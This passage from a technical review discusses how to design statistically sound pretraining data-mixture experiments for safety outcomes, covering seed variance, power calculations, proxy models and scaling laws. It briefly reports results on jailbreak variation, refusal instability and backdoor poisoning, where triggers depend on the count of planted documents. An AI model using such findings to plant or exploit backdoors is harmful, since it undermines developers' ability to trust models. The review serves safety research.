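There is less evidence on safety measures, and some of it concerns older models. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports repeated pretraining runs of BERT, a language model from 2018. Each pretrained model was finetuned five times to identify whom a pronoun refers to, then tested for gender bias in its answers. Across the pretrained models, the five-run average bias score varied by ±0.11 around 0.45, compared with the ±0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022), BERT models with different pretraining seeds had only weakly correlated bias scores for professions.

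Van der Wal and colleagues also saw large variation in gender bias, but they attribute it to unreliable tests, some with few questions, rather than to real differences between models. Unreliable tests can't fully explain the variation in BERT, because one of the pretrained models still stood out after many more finetuning runs.

Results can also vary with the finetuning seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that some cognitive biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, but averages over three seeds showed stable patterns. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), harmfulness scores varied across five models finetuned in the same way, but finetuning increased harmfulness in every case, so the direction of an effect can be clear even when its size is not.

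*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had compared how refusal works within one run or between different kinds of model, but never across repeated runs of the same data recipe. None of these studies reports the standard deviation of a toxicity score, or of a rate of misaligned choices, over repeated pretraining runs, so anyone planning a safety experiment has to estimate it from their own repeats. Kirouane and Petrocheilos advise doing this before making any comparisons.

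### More prompts don't replace more runs

Most published error bars on safety scores estimate how much the score would change if researchers tested the same model again with other prompts or questions. They don't include the variation that would come from training the model again.

Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and τ the standard deviation of the score for a single answer. With n runs per arm and the same m prompts for every run, the variance of an arm's average is

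σ²/n + τ²/(nm)

Suppose σ is 2 points, τ is 25 points and there are 3,000 prompts. One run then has a standard error of 2.05 points. An error bar based only on the prompts would be ±0.46, less than a quarter of that. Adding another 3,000 prompts would lower the standard error to 2.03, while adding a second run would lower it to 1.45. Researchers also need a varied set of prompts to generalize to other prompts, however many runs they do.

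*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of temperature and sampling seed. For 18 to 28% of the prompts, the label changed between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. But by the same formula, even if a quarter of the prompts were coin flips between refusal and compliance, the overall refusal rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Averaging over prompts and repeated answers removes most of this noise, but it does not reduce the noise from training.

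Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they were separate units. In a data mixture experiment, the unit is the pretraining run. Five finetuning runs on one base model therefore count as one test of its pretraining mixture, as the BERT results illustrate. Checkpoints from one pretraining run also count as one test, because they share their starting weights and most of their training.

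Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as matched brackets, improves later training. They trained most configurations once and called a gain stable if its average exceeded its standard deviation over the later checkpoints. This check helps exclude brief fluctuations within a run, but a gain caused by a lucky seed could still pass it. The warm-up also improved scores by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and data mixture, which is stronger evidence than the stability check because each combination required its own pair of runs. They repeated one pair with three seeds.

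### Which published gaps could be chance?

Single runs can provide evidence if the gap between arms is large enough. With n runs per arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A gap is conventionally significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so σ must be below the gap divided by 2.77 with one run per arm, or by 1.96 with two. The table applies these thresholds to results from the safety studies, all in percentage points or points on a 100-point scale.

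| Comparison | Gap | Runs per arm | σ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues: aligned vs. misaligned text, base model, matching questions | 42 | 1 | 15.2 |
| Tice and colleagues: misaligned text vs. unfiltered, base model, matching questions | 6 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Tice and colleagues: the same two models after post-training | 8 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Minder and colleagues: reflections throughout vs. none, moral dilemmas | 18.2 | 1 | 6.6 |
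| Li and colleagues: 10% vs. 0% forum text after DPO, Toxigen | 11.4 | 2 | 5.8 |
| Li and colleagues: 10% vs. 0% after supervised finetuning, Toxigen | 1.65 | 2 | 0.8 |

The 42-point gap would be distinguishable from noise even if the noise were three times the 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured for a different outcome. The versions with late documents also support this result, since aligned text again beat misaligned text by a wide margin. With noise of 4.4 points, the gaps of 11 and 18 points would also be distinguishable, but the 6-point gap and the 8-point gap, which is the reversal after post-training, would not.

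These limits assume normally distributed scores. A failed run could produce a large gap on its own, which is another reason to check the loss curves.

### Calculating the number of runs

To plan an experiment, researchers choose the smallest gap they care about, δ, and how often they want to detect it if it exists. The usual choice is 80% of the time. The measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. The measured gap also varies around the true one, and in 80% of experiments it is no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. The true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

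δ = (1.96 + 0.84) σ√(2/n)

Solving for the number of runs per arm gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7(σ/δ)²

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. The formula applies when σ is known, but researchers usually have to estimate σ from the same few runs, so they need a t-test, which has a stricter threshold. The last column accounts for the stricter threshold.

| True gap, if σ is 2 points | Runs per arm by the formula | Runs per arm for a t-test |
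|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 63 | 64 |
| 2 points | 16 | 17 |
| 5 points | 3 | 4 |
| 10 points | 1 | 3 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos aim for 90% power instead of 80%, which replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and requires about a third more runs. With their σ of 4.4, they would have needed 11 runs per arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, but they could not run that many in either case.

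Even those numbers are rough, because with only three runs the 95% interval for σ extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would take 3 runs per arm at the lower end of that interval and about 400 at the upper end. A small pilot can show that noise is a serious problem, but its estimate of σ is too imprecise to determine the right number of runs.

If failed runs make it doubtful that the results are normally distributed, a permutation test is safer. It measures how often a random relabelling of the runs would give a gap at least as large as the real one. Three runs per arm allow only 20 relabellings, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Four per arm allow 70, which lowers it to 0.03. This test therefore needs at least four runs per arm to reach significance at the 5% level, however large the gap. With five per arm and no overlap between the arms,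 as in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the p-value is 0.008.

### Twelve runs, spread out or repeated

The formula covers two arms, but a researcher who wants to know how toxicity changes with the share of forum text has to choose between testing more shares and repeating each one more times. The table compares three ways to divide 12 runs among shares from 0% to 25%, again assuming σ is 2 points. The dip is how far the outcome at 12.5% falls below a straight line between the outcomes at 0% and 25%, estimated by fitting a quadratic.

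| Design | Standard error of straight-line change from 0% to 25% | Standard error of dip |
|---|---|---|
| Six shares, two runs each | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Three shares, four runs each | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Two shares, six runs each | 1.2 | cannot estimate |

The quadratic fitted to the DPO scores from the 4chan experiment dips by 9.2 points, which is more than six standard errors for the design with six shares. If noise was anywhere near 2 points, testing six shares with two runs each, as Li and colleagues did, was well worth a less precise estimate of the overall change.

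The three-share design is slightly more precise than theirs on both measures, but it can't test for a quadratic term. It would suit a follow-up experiment, after earlier runs have established the rough shape of the curve.

A fitted curve estimates the value at each share partly from runs at neighbouring shares, so not every mixture needs repeats. The design as a whole still needs enough repeats to estimate the noise.

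### Getting more out of each run

**Pooling.** If noise is about the same for every mixture, researchers can combine the repeats from the whole design into one estimate of σ. With two runs per mixture,

σ² ≈ Σ(difference between the two runs)² / (2 × number of mixtures)

Two arms with two runs each leave two degrees of freedom, so a gap has to exceed 4.3 times the estimated σ to be significant. Estimating σ from all six mixtures in the 4chan design gives six degrees of freedom and lowers the threshold to 2.4 times. This assumes that σ is the same for every mixture, which needs checking because a model that is often toxic may vary more from seed to seed than one that almost never is.

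**Shared seeds.** Researchers can give every arm the same set of seeds and compare runs in pairs that share a seed. If ρ is the correlation between scores with the same seed, the variance of the difference within a pair is 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of runs needed. The correlation may be much lower in practice, because different mixtures produce different training batches even with the same seed. In the loss measurements by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, fixing the starting weights lowered the variance by only about a quarter, and with five runs the true reduction could be zero. Sharing a set of seeds requires no extra runs, but using a single seed for all arms would leave open whether the effect depends on that seed.

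One way to estimate noise with less computation is to copy a nearly finished model and complete its training several times. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and completed the last tenth three times, each on a separate set of documents. This takes 1.2 times the computation of one full run, compared with three times for three full runs. The standard deviation was 0.1 points for the average of ten tasks and up to 0.9 points for a single task.

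These figures are best read as a lower bound on the noise between seeds, because the branches share their starting weights and the first 90% of their data. A gap no larger than the noise between branches is almost certainly not evidence of an effect, but a larger gap may still be due to the seed. Gao and colleagues used this estimate to defend their single runs, in which adding web addresses to the training documents raised the average score by one point. The method also helped in all six settings they tried (four model sizes and two further web collections). If it had no effect, the chance of six gains out of six would be 1 in 64.

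### Many outcomes, many chances

A safety experiment may measure toxicity towards several groups, refusals, misaligned choices and general ability. If the mixtures have no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With the seven chat evaluations in OpenAI's midtraining test, the same chance would be 30%. The two differences found there were in opposite directions, which could easily happen by chance.

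The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes. With ten outcomes, the 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 2.81, and detecting a gap as large as σ takes 27 runs per arm instead of 16. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

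Both corrections can be too strict when outcomes are correlated, as different toxicity scores from the same models probably are. Researchers can account for this correlation with a permutation test that repeatedly relabels whole runs and records the largest standardized gap across all outcomes after each relabeling.

An experiment needs fewer repeat runs if the researcher chooses one or two main outcomes before training and treats the rest as exploratory. Limiting the number of comparisons between mixtures also reduces the runs needed. Six mixtures with different shares of forum text allow 15 pairwise comparisons, but a researcher who fits one curve across them needs only two tests, one for an overall trend and one for a bend.

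## When do results from small models hold for large ones?

Experiments with small proxy models assume that the mixtures would compare the same way at the target size. Several teams have tested this assumption for loss and ability benchmarks. It held well in some tests and failed badly in others, depending on the outcome measured, the learning rate and how often the training text repeats.

### Three hundred pairs of datasets

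Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, *DataDecide*. They prepared 25 training sets. Some were well-known web collections, some were stricter selections from those collections, and three blended two collections in different shares. Others left out one kind of text, such as code or Reddit posts. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each set with three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on 100 billion tokens. At the smaller sizes, they stopped the runs for the second and third seeds early to save compute.

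The researchers ranked the 25 datasets by the 1-billion-parameter models' average score on ten multiple-choice tests over the three seeds. They then checked how many of the 300 possible pairs of datasets fell in the same order when ranked by smaller models' results. Guessing would get half of the pairs right.

Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80% of the 300 pairs. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so each of these runs takes about 2% of the compute of a target run. That accuracy for so little compute suits a developer who wants one of the better datasets. But the predictions were wrong for about 60 pairs, probably mostly pairs of similar quality. A safety researcher who wants to know whether 10% forum text is better than 15% is also comparing two similar datasets.

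Some of the errors may come from noise in the target ranking. For some datasets, the standard deviation between seeds at 1 billion parameters was as high as 2 points of accuracy on most tests. Suppose one dataset is one point better than another and both vary that much. Three full-size runs of each would then rank them correctly only 73% of the time, so no small model could be expected to match the target ranking on every pair.

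Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a formula to results from several model sizes and extrapolating to the target size. None led to better decisions than ranking datasets at a single size with the same compute, even though extrapolation can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, which single-size ranking can't do. The trends for different datasets often crossed, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise.

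### Some tests transfer much better than others

The 80% is for the average of ten tests, and individual tests vary widely in how well small models predict them. Small models predicted the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the compute. MMLU also took little compute to predict, while HellaSwag needed much larger proxies. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, only partly trained versions of the target models did better than chance. So no proxy size is big enough in general, and a size that works for one safety outcome may fail for another.

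Scoring small models by the probability they give to the correct answer, instead of by accuracy, improved predictions a lot on some tests. With this score, results from models of about 10 million parameters, trained with 0.01% of the target's compute, were enough to get over 80% of decisions right on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests. Small models almost never produce a working answer on the programming tests, so their accuracy there had predicted nothing. On two mathematics tests, the new score didn't help to predict the target models' accuracy. It did predict the probability that the target models gave to correct answers, but that may not be what a researcher wants to know.

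The choice of score matters for safety. The gains came from using the plain probability of the correct answer, or the combined probability of all the answers, right and wrong. Scores that compare the right answer with the wrong ones behaved much like accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the combined probability may indicate how much text on the subject a model has trained on. If so, the plain probability of toxic sentences could transfer very well and still be a poor measure, because it would mostly reflect how much forum text a mixture contains. Comparing the probability of toxic sentences with that of harmless ones would be fairer, but that score resembles the ones that brought no gain.

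### How small can a proxy be?

For *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues trained small proxy models of four sizes on the same mixtures as a set of 1-billion-parameter models, then ranked the mixtures at each model size by average bits per byte on 52 tasks. The ranking from proxies with 30 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens, had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from the 1-billion-parameter models. Proxies with 15 million parameters were nearly as good. For proxies with 1 million parameters, the correlation fell to 0.73, which they consider too unreliable for choosing mixtures.

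This is consistent with *RegMix*, whose proxies predicted the order of larger models almost perfectly, because those proxies had about 15 million parameters, not the stated 1 million. Anyone who used the stated size instead of the size in the code would get much worse proxies.

Rank correlation and decision accuracy are on different scales. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.90 means about 86% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.73 means about 77%. By this conversion, the 30-million-parameter proxies in *Olmix* did slightly better than the 150-million-parameter ones in *DataDecide*. This is probably because *Olmix* used a continuous score at both sizes, averaged over many more tasks, while *DataDecide* had to predict accuracy.

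Toxicity is a plausible candidate for small proxy models, because toxicity scores for generated text are also continuous and a model with 30 million parameters can write insults. Two-option questions about deceiving a developer are much less suitable, because models that small would score near 50% whatever mixture they were trained on.

### A slightly different learning rate can change the winner

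Which data mixture performs best in a small-model experiment can depend on the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each training step. Most researchers use one rate for all mixtures because it seems fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this choice in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a filtered web collection, and on a stricter version from which they had removed more documents with repeated phrases. DCLM gave better validation loss and benchmark scores at the lower of two similar learning rates, but the stricter version did better on both at the slightly higher rate.

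A single training step shows how this can happen. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the training text, v the gradient of the validation loss, H the matrix of the validation loss's second derivatives and η the learning rate. The step moves the parameters by −ηg, and a Taylor expansion gives the change in validation loss as approximately

Δ ≈ −η (v·g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term is the progress from moving the parameters in a direction that helps on both the training text and the validation text. The second is the effect of curvature, which can cancel part of that progress when the step is too long. Suppose v·g is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.9 for dataset B, while gᵀHg is 8 for A and 4 for B.

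| Learning rate | Drop in loss, A | Drop in loss, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0096 | 0.0088 |
| 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.070 |

A is better at low values of η and B is better at high ones. They tie at η = 2 × 0.1 / 4 = 0.05, which is twice the difference in the first quantity divided by the difference in the second. When η is far below 0.05, the squared term is negligible and the ranking depends only on v·g.

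Real training takes thousands of steps, so this is an intuition, not a proof. Wang and colleagues proved a related result for random-feature models, which are much simpler networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. If such a network is wide enough and the learning rate is low enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as they would in an infinitely wide network.

Their remedy is to train proxies at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, well below the 3 × 10⁻⁴ that is normal for a model of 125 million parameters. They tested it on 23 datasets, including ten mixtures of sources from the Pile. The target models had 774 million or 1 billion parameters, and the researchers tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for each dataset, as a developer would. With ordinary learning rates, the proxies' rankings of the datasets by validation loss had a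 correlation below 0.75 with the rankings from the 774-million-parameter targets. With rates below 10⁻⁴, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy. The low rates also reduced the variation between seeds.

Wang and colleagues argue that *DataDecide* may be misleading because its target models used the same settings for every dataset. But their experiment answers a different question. It compares the best that each dataset can achieve, while *DataDecide* compares datasets under a fixed procedure. For safety, a combination of the two is more realistic, because a developer would tune the learning rate for low loss and accept the resulting toxicity. An experiment can copy this by tuning the learning rate for loss on each mixture before looking at any safety scores.

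### Could such a model be steered?

The expansion works for any smooth outcome, with v as the gradient of that outcome. A very low learning rate might therefore also give a stable ranking of mixtures by the probability that models assign to toxic sentences relative to harmless ones. This argument does not extend to steerability, which requires a model that has already learned something to steer.

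A rough calculation shows how little such a model learns. The 125-million-parameter proxies trained for about 19,000 steps, and their optimizer, AdamW, typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a parameter can therefore move at most about 0.02 in total, even if every step goes in the same direction. That is about the typical size of GPT-2's random starting values. At the normal rate, it could move 300 times as far. Wang and colleagues call such low rates impractical for complete training because learning is so slow.

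She and her colleagues give a reason to expect steering to fail on these models. In one model, the direction for anger looked like noise in every layer until about 48% of the way through pretraining, and steering towards anger began to work at about 68%. Steering towards surprise, disgust and sadness began to work later and had weaker effects. Steering towards correct answers on reasoning tests lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. A comparison of undertrained models could therefore get even the sign of an effect wrong.

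Post-training would probably fail as well. DPO on pairs of answers means little if the model can barely write either answer. Finetuning at a normal learning rate would have to teach the model most of its language ability, which would probably outweigh the effect of the pretraining mixture. These are inferences, since Wang and colleagues did not steer or post-train their proxy models.

For steerability and for behaviour after post-training, proxies therefore need ordinary learning rates and enough training to write coherent text. The ranking of mixtures may still be reversed. Researchers can check for this by training new proxies on two or three of the mixtures at half and at twice the usual learning rate, applying the same steering or post-training, and seeing whether the order stays the same. If it changes, the original result depends on the learning rate as well as the mixture.

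### Scarce text repeats more in a longer run

A small run can use the same data mixture as a large one but repeat the data less. Suppose a forum has 5 billion tokens of posts and the target run will use 200 billion tokens, 10% of them from the forum. The target run needs 20 billion forum tokens, so it goes through every post, including any insults, four times. A proxy run of 10 billion tokens with the same 10% share needs only 1 billion forum tokens, so it uses a fifth of the posts and repeats none.

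Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, show how to remove this difference. If a run has T tokens, and a source with n tokens has the share h, the run repeats that source

T × h / n

times. A run that is S times shorter repeats it only T × h / (S × n) times. But if the researchers also keep only one in S of the source's documents, the number becomes

(T/S) × h / (n/S) = T × h / n

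which is the same as in the long run. In the forum example, S is 20, so the proxy should draw on 250 million tokens of posts. It will then go through them four times.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with mixtures of a web collection and WikiText, a set of about 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles. For each model size, they looked for the share of WikiText that gave the lowest loss on other WikiText articles, first in the full-length target runs of about 3.7 billion tokens and then in runs a sixteenth as long. The errors in the table are the differences between the two shares, in percentage points.

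| Parameters | Best WikiText share in long runs | Error, ordinary short runs | Error, repetition matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | about 75% | 25 | 55 |
| 124 million | 35% | 65 | 20 |
| 757 million | 15% | 75 | 5 |
| 1.17 billion | 15% | 85 | 10 |

At 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture in ordinary short runs was WikiText alone, because a short run goes through it only about twice. A long run on WikiText alone would go through it 32 times, and the best share in long runs was 15%. Matching the long run's repetitions in the short runs cut the error in the estimated best share from 85 percentage points to 10. An error of that size may matter little, since the loss hardly differed between 15% and 20% WikiText. Results were similar with biomedical abstracts in place of WikiText.

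Matching made things worse at 30 million parameters. Models this small did best with about 24 repetitions, and a sixteenth of WikiText is only 7 million tokens, too little to learn from no matter how often it is repeated. With three sources, a single short length was no longer enough to get close to the best mixture, and the researchers needed two lengths at 757 million parameters and four at 124 million. They could also predict well without matching by extrapolating from several lengths, but this used 19% to 94% of the target's token budget.

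These experiments varied the length of training but kept the model size the same in each comparison. A typical proxy is both smaller and trained for less time. In the second column, the best WikiText share was five times as high at 30 million parameters as at 1.17 billion, even though the text and the number of tokens were the same. Matching repetitions can't correct for that difference, so if toxic text is scarce, the best share in a tiny model may be far from the best share in a large one.

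Keeping shares and repetitions equal also means that the larger run includes more distinct documents from each source. Some behaviours depend on the number of documents more than on their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested hidden trigger phrases in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that whether a trigger worked depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. Ordinary toxicity may not behave like this, but if it does, a proxy with the same share will underestimate the effect in the larger model.

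### Rankings that reverse as models grow

Some kinds of comparison regularly reverse between small and large models, and *DataDecide* can hide them because it averages over many kinds. Comparisons between stricter and lighter quality filters seem to be one example. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), keeping only the top 3% of web text gave the best accuracy with little compute, but progressively lighter filters overtook it as compute increased. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) estimates how much compute it takes, for a given amount of text, before using no filter works best. A small experiment on toxicity filters could therefore overstate how much strict filtering improves a large model's abilities, or understate how much it harms them.

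Sharp thresholds can also prevent small-model results from holding for large models. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and measured how many of the facts models memorized. A 70-million-parameter model memorized almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. When the share was fixed, models below a certain size also memorized almost nothing, while somewhat larger ones memorized more than 60% of the facts. Training for much longer barely helped.

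Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. A small model lowers its loss most by using its capacity for patterns in the web text, which come up far more often than any one person's birthday. Storing the biographies is worthwhile only when the model has capacity to spare or the biographies become common enough. The critical share falls as models grow, so a small proxy might show no effect from a source that has a large effect at the target size.

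Toxicity is less likely than factual knowledge to have such a threshold. Insults reuse a small vocabulary, so even tiny models can learn them. Knowledge of dangerous chemistry is much more like the biographies, so finding no effect in small models would be poor evidence that such text is harmless in large ones.

### What has been tested on safety outcomes

In the closest direct test, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have truly dangerous skills. They removed either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens within documents, then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At every model size, removing tokens raised the loss on medical text more than removing documents did.

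Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered text could match the token-filtered model's medical loss with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. A researcher relying on a small proxy model would have picked the right method but badly underestimated how well it works. The smaller models were too weak to give any signal on medical exam questions, so the comparison across sizes uses loss.

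*IF-GUIDE* (2025) gives encouraging but indirect evidence for toxicity. The method estimates which training tokens make a model toxic, then trains a new model to avoid learning from them. The researchers picked the tokens using proxy models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, and the smallest often worked about as well as the largest. Compared with using the same model as proxy and target, using a different proxy changed toxicity scores by at most 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small models can evidently help to find toxic text, but this experiment didn't test whether they rank data mixtures correctly.

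*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) predicted how well probes would detect harmful content in the next larger model of a family, and the predictions were within 0.02 of the true error in 72% of cases. The experiments varied model size and the number of labelled examples, but not the training mixture.

In experiments with added safety text, only some results held across model sizes. Models trained with and without safety verdicts ranked in the same order at every size tested, but adding the assistant's reflections helped far less on moral dilemmas at 1.7 billion parameters than at 3 billion. The smaller models had also trained on a fifth as many tokens, so size may not be the only cause.

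None of these experiments compares models of two sizes that were trained on the same toxic mixtures and then steered or post-trained. Li and colleagues' 4chan models all had about 1 billion parameters, so it is an open question whether a dip at 10 to 15% 4chan data would appear in a model a tenth or ten times that size.

The dip may move in larger models. In Merullo and colleagues' work on factual relations, a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer than half as many examples of the subject and answer appearing together as a 1-billion-parameter model did before relations had a clear linear form. Larger models also usually train on more text, so the same share supplies more examples. If toxicity follows the same pattern, a large model would need a smaller share of toxic text to form a clear direction, and the best share would be lower than in the proxy. This is a guess, but it can be tested,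 and a developer who copied the 10% from a small model would be assuming that it is wrong.

### Two ways to find out

A first test needs no new pretraining, because Magnusson and colleagues released all their models, more than 30,000 checkpoints in total. They point out that others can run new evaluations on them with little extra compute. Researchers could have every model continue the same prompts, score the continuations for toxicity and calculate decision accuracy for the 300 pairs of datasets. They could then apply identical steering or DPO to each model to see whether rankings by steerability transfer as well as rankings by toxicity. The main weakness is that these datasets were not built to differ in toxicity. The versions with and without Reddit posts come closest, and if the others are about equally toxic, the rankings will mostly be noise.

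The other test, done within the mixture experiment, is whether the mixtures rank in the same order at the proxy and target sizes. Four mixtures trained at both sizes, as in the two-forum example, have 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would agree completely only about 4% of the time. With three mixtures, the chance is 17%, which is too high for agreement to mean much. The four mixtures should include shares on both sides of any dip seen in the small models, and at least one of them needs repeat runs at the target size. Without repeat runs, if two mixtures swap places, the cause could be either the model's size or the seed.

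## Can scaling laws predict safety properties at larger scale?

Small models can show which of two mixtures is better, but a developer may also want a number, such as how toxic the large model will be or how much of a mixture's advantage will remain. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to runs of several sizes and then use to predict a larger one. For loss, the usual form comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

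loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of parameters halves the second term.

### Where the mixture enters the formula

These five constants describe a single mixture. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, tried two ways of extending the formula to any mixture. In their additive law, the mixture moves only the floor, which becomes

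E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + …)

where hᵢ is the share of source i. In their joint law, A and B also depend on the shares, so the mixture also changes how much a model gains from more parameters or more text. The exponents α and β are the same for every mixture. Letting them vary too brought little improvement.

The choice between the additive and joint forms determines whether the best mixture can change with model size. Suppose α is 0.5, there is enough text to make the data term negligible, and n is the model size in units of 100 million parameters. In the additive example, mixture P has a loss of 2.0 + 1/√n and mixture Q has a loss of 2.1 + 1/√n. In the joint example, P has a loss of 2.0 + 1.2/√n and Q has a loss of 2.1 + 0.9/√n.

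| Parameters | Additive, P | Additive, Q | Joint, P | Joint, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| 400 million | 2.50 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.55 |
| 1.6 billion | 2.25 | 2.35 | 2.30 | 2.33 |
| 10 billion | 2.10 | 2.20 | 2.12 | 2.19 |

Under the additive law, P is better by 0.10 at every model size. Under the joint law, Q is better below 900 million parameters and P is better above that size. The two tie at 900 million, where √n = 0.3/0.1 = 3.

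In principle, the results from the two smaller sizes are enough to predict this crossing. But if the measured gap at 400 million parameters were off by 0.02, the predicted crossing would move to about 590 million or 1.9 billion parameters, even with the exponent known exactly. This sensitivity may be why extrapolation in *DataDecide* led to no better decisions than ranking datasets at a single small size.

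### How well the fits predicted larger runs

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, extrapolate the length of training but not the size of the model. Their formula for the loss on source i, with share rᵢ after s training steps, is

lossᵢ = (Aᵢ / rᵢ^αᵢ) × (Bᵢ / s^βᵢ + Cᵢ)

They trained models with 280 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and measured the loss every 5 billion. They predicted the last measurement from the earlier ones with an average error below 0.2%. This was an easy test because they only had to extrapolate from 95 to 100 billion tokens. They also trained 1-billion-parameter models on the mixture that the formula recommended, and these did about as well as models trained on the RegMix mixture. The formula has no term for model size, so it could not predict the larger models' loss.

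The formula also fails at a share of zero, where the predicted loss is infinite. Ye and colleagues avoided power laws in the share for this reason. A safety researcher studying the effect of removing a source entirely needs a formula that gives a finite loss at zero.

To predict larger models, Ye and colleagues combined three laws:

1. For each mixture and small model size, they fitted a power law to the loss during training and extended it to a longer run.
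2. For each mixture, they fitted a power law to those extended losses across model sizes and extended it to the target size.
3. They fitted their log-linear law to the predicted target losses and used it to search for the best mixture.

The method needs many training runs. *Chameleon* (2025) counts 80 in its cost estimate, with 20 mixtures at each of four proxy model sizes. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of the recommended mixture performed about as well as one trained on the default mixture for 48% more steps. Each mixture has its own size curve, so the best mixture can change with model size. But the third fit uses the results of the first two as if they were measurements, so any errors in them carry over.

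Shukor and colleagues fitted each scaling law to language models of four sizes at once, from 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on mixtures of seven sources. They then predicted losses for four mixtures at 3 billion parameters and one at 7 billion. The average error was 1.4% for the additive law and 1.3% for the joint one. The joint law was much more accurate on Wikipedia (2.1% error compared with 4.5%), but the additive law was more accurate on five of the seven sources. These results give little reason to think that the best mixture of these sources changes much over this range of model sizes.

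The errors were much larger for the new sizes than for the runs used in fitting. On GitHub code, the joint law's error rose from 0.54% to 2.51%. Even a 1% error on a loss of 2.6 is 0.026, and in the 4chan experiment, 10% forum text changed the loss on web text by only 0.02. Such errors matter less for comparing mixtures if they shift every prediction in the same direction, but this test included only one mixture at 7 billion parameters, so it couldn't show whether they do.

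The evidence for changing mixtures in midtraining is stronger. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, assume that a model divides a limited capacity among kinds of content. In the resulting formula, the mixture affects only terms that shrink as the model grows. They fitted the formula to models with 590 million to 7 billion parameters, then trained a 55-billion-parameter model on the recommended mixture. All these models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. The 55-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2% on seven ability tests, compared with 51.4% for a mixture chosen on small models without correcting for size. In their fits, the best share of knowledge text increased with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code decreased.

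### From loss to behaviour

Developers care about loss mainly because it helps to predict what a model can do. Li, Gu and Zhang make this second prediction with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = c + a / (1 + exp(k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + … + b))

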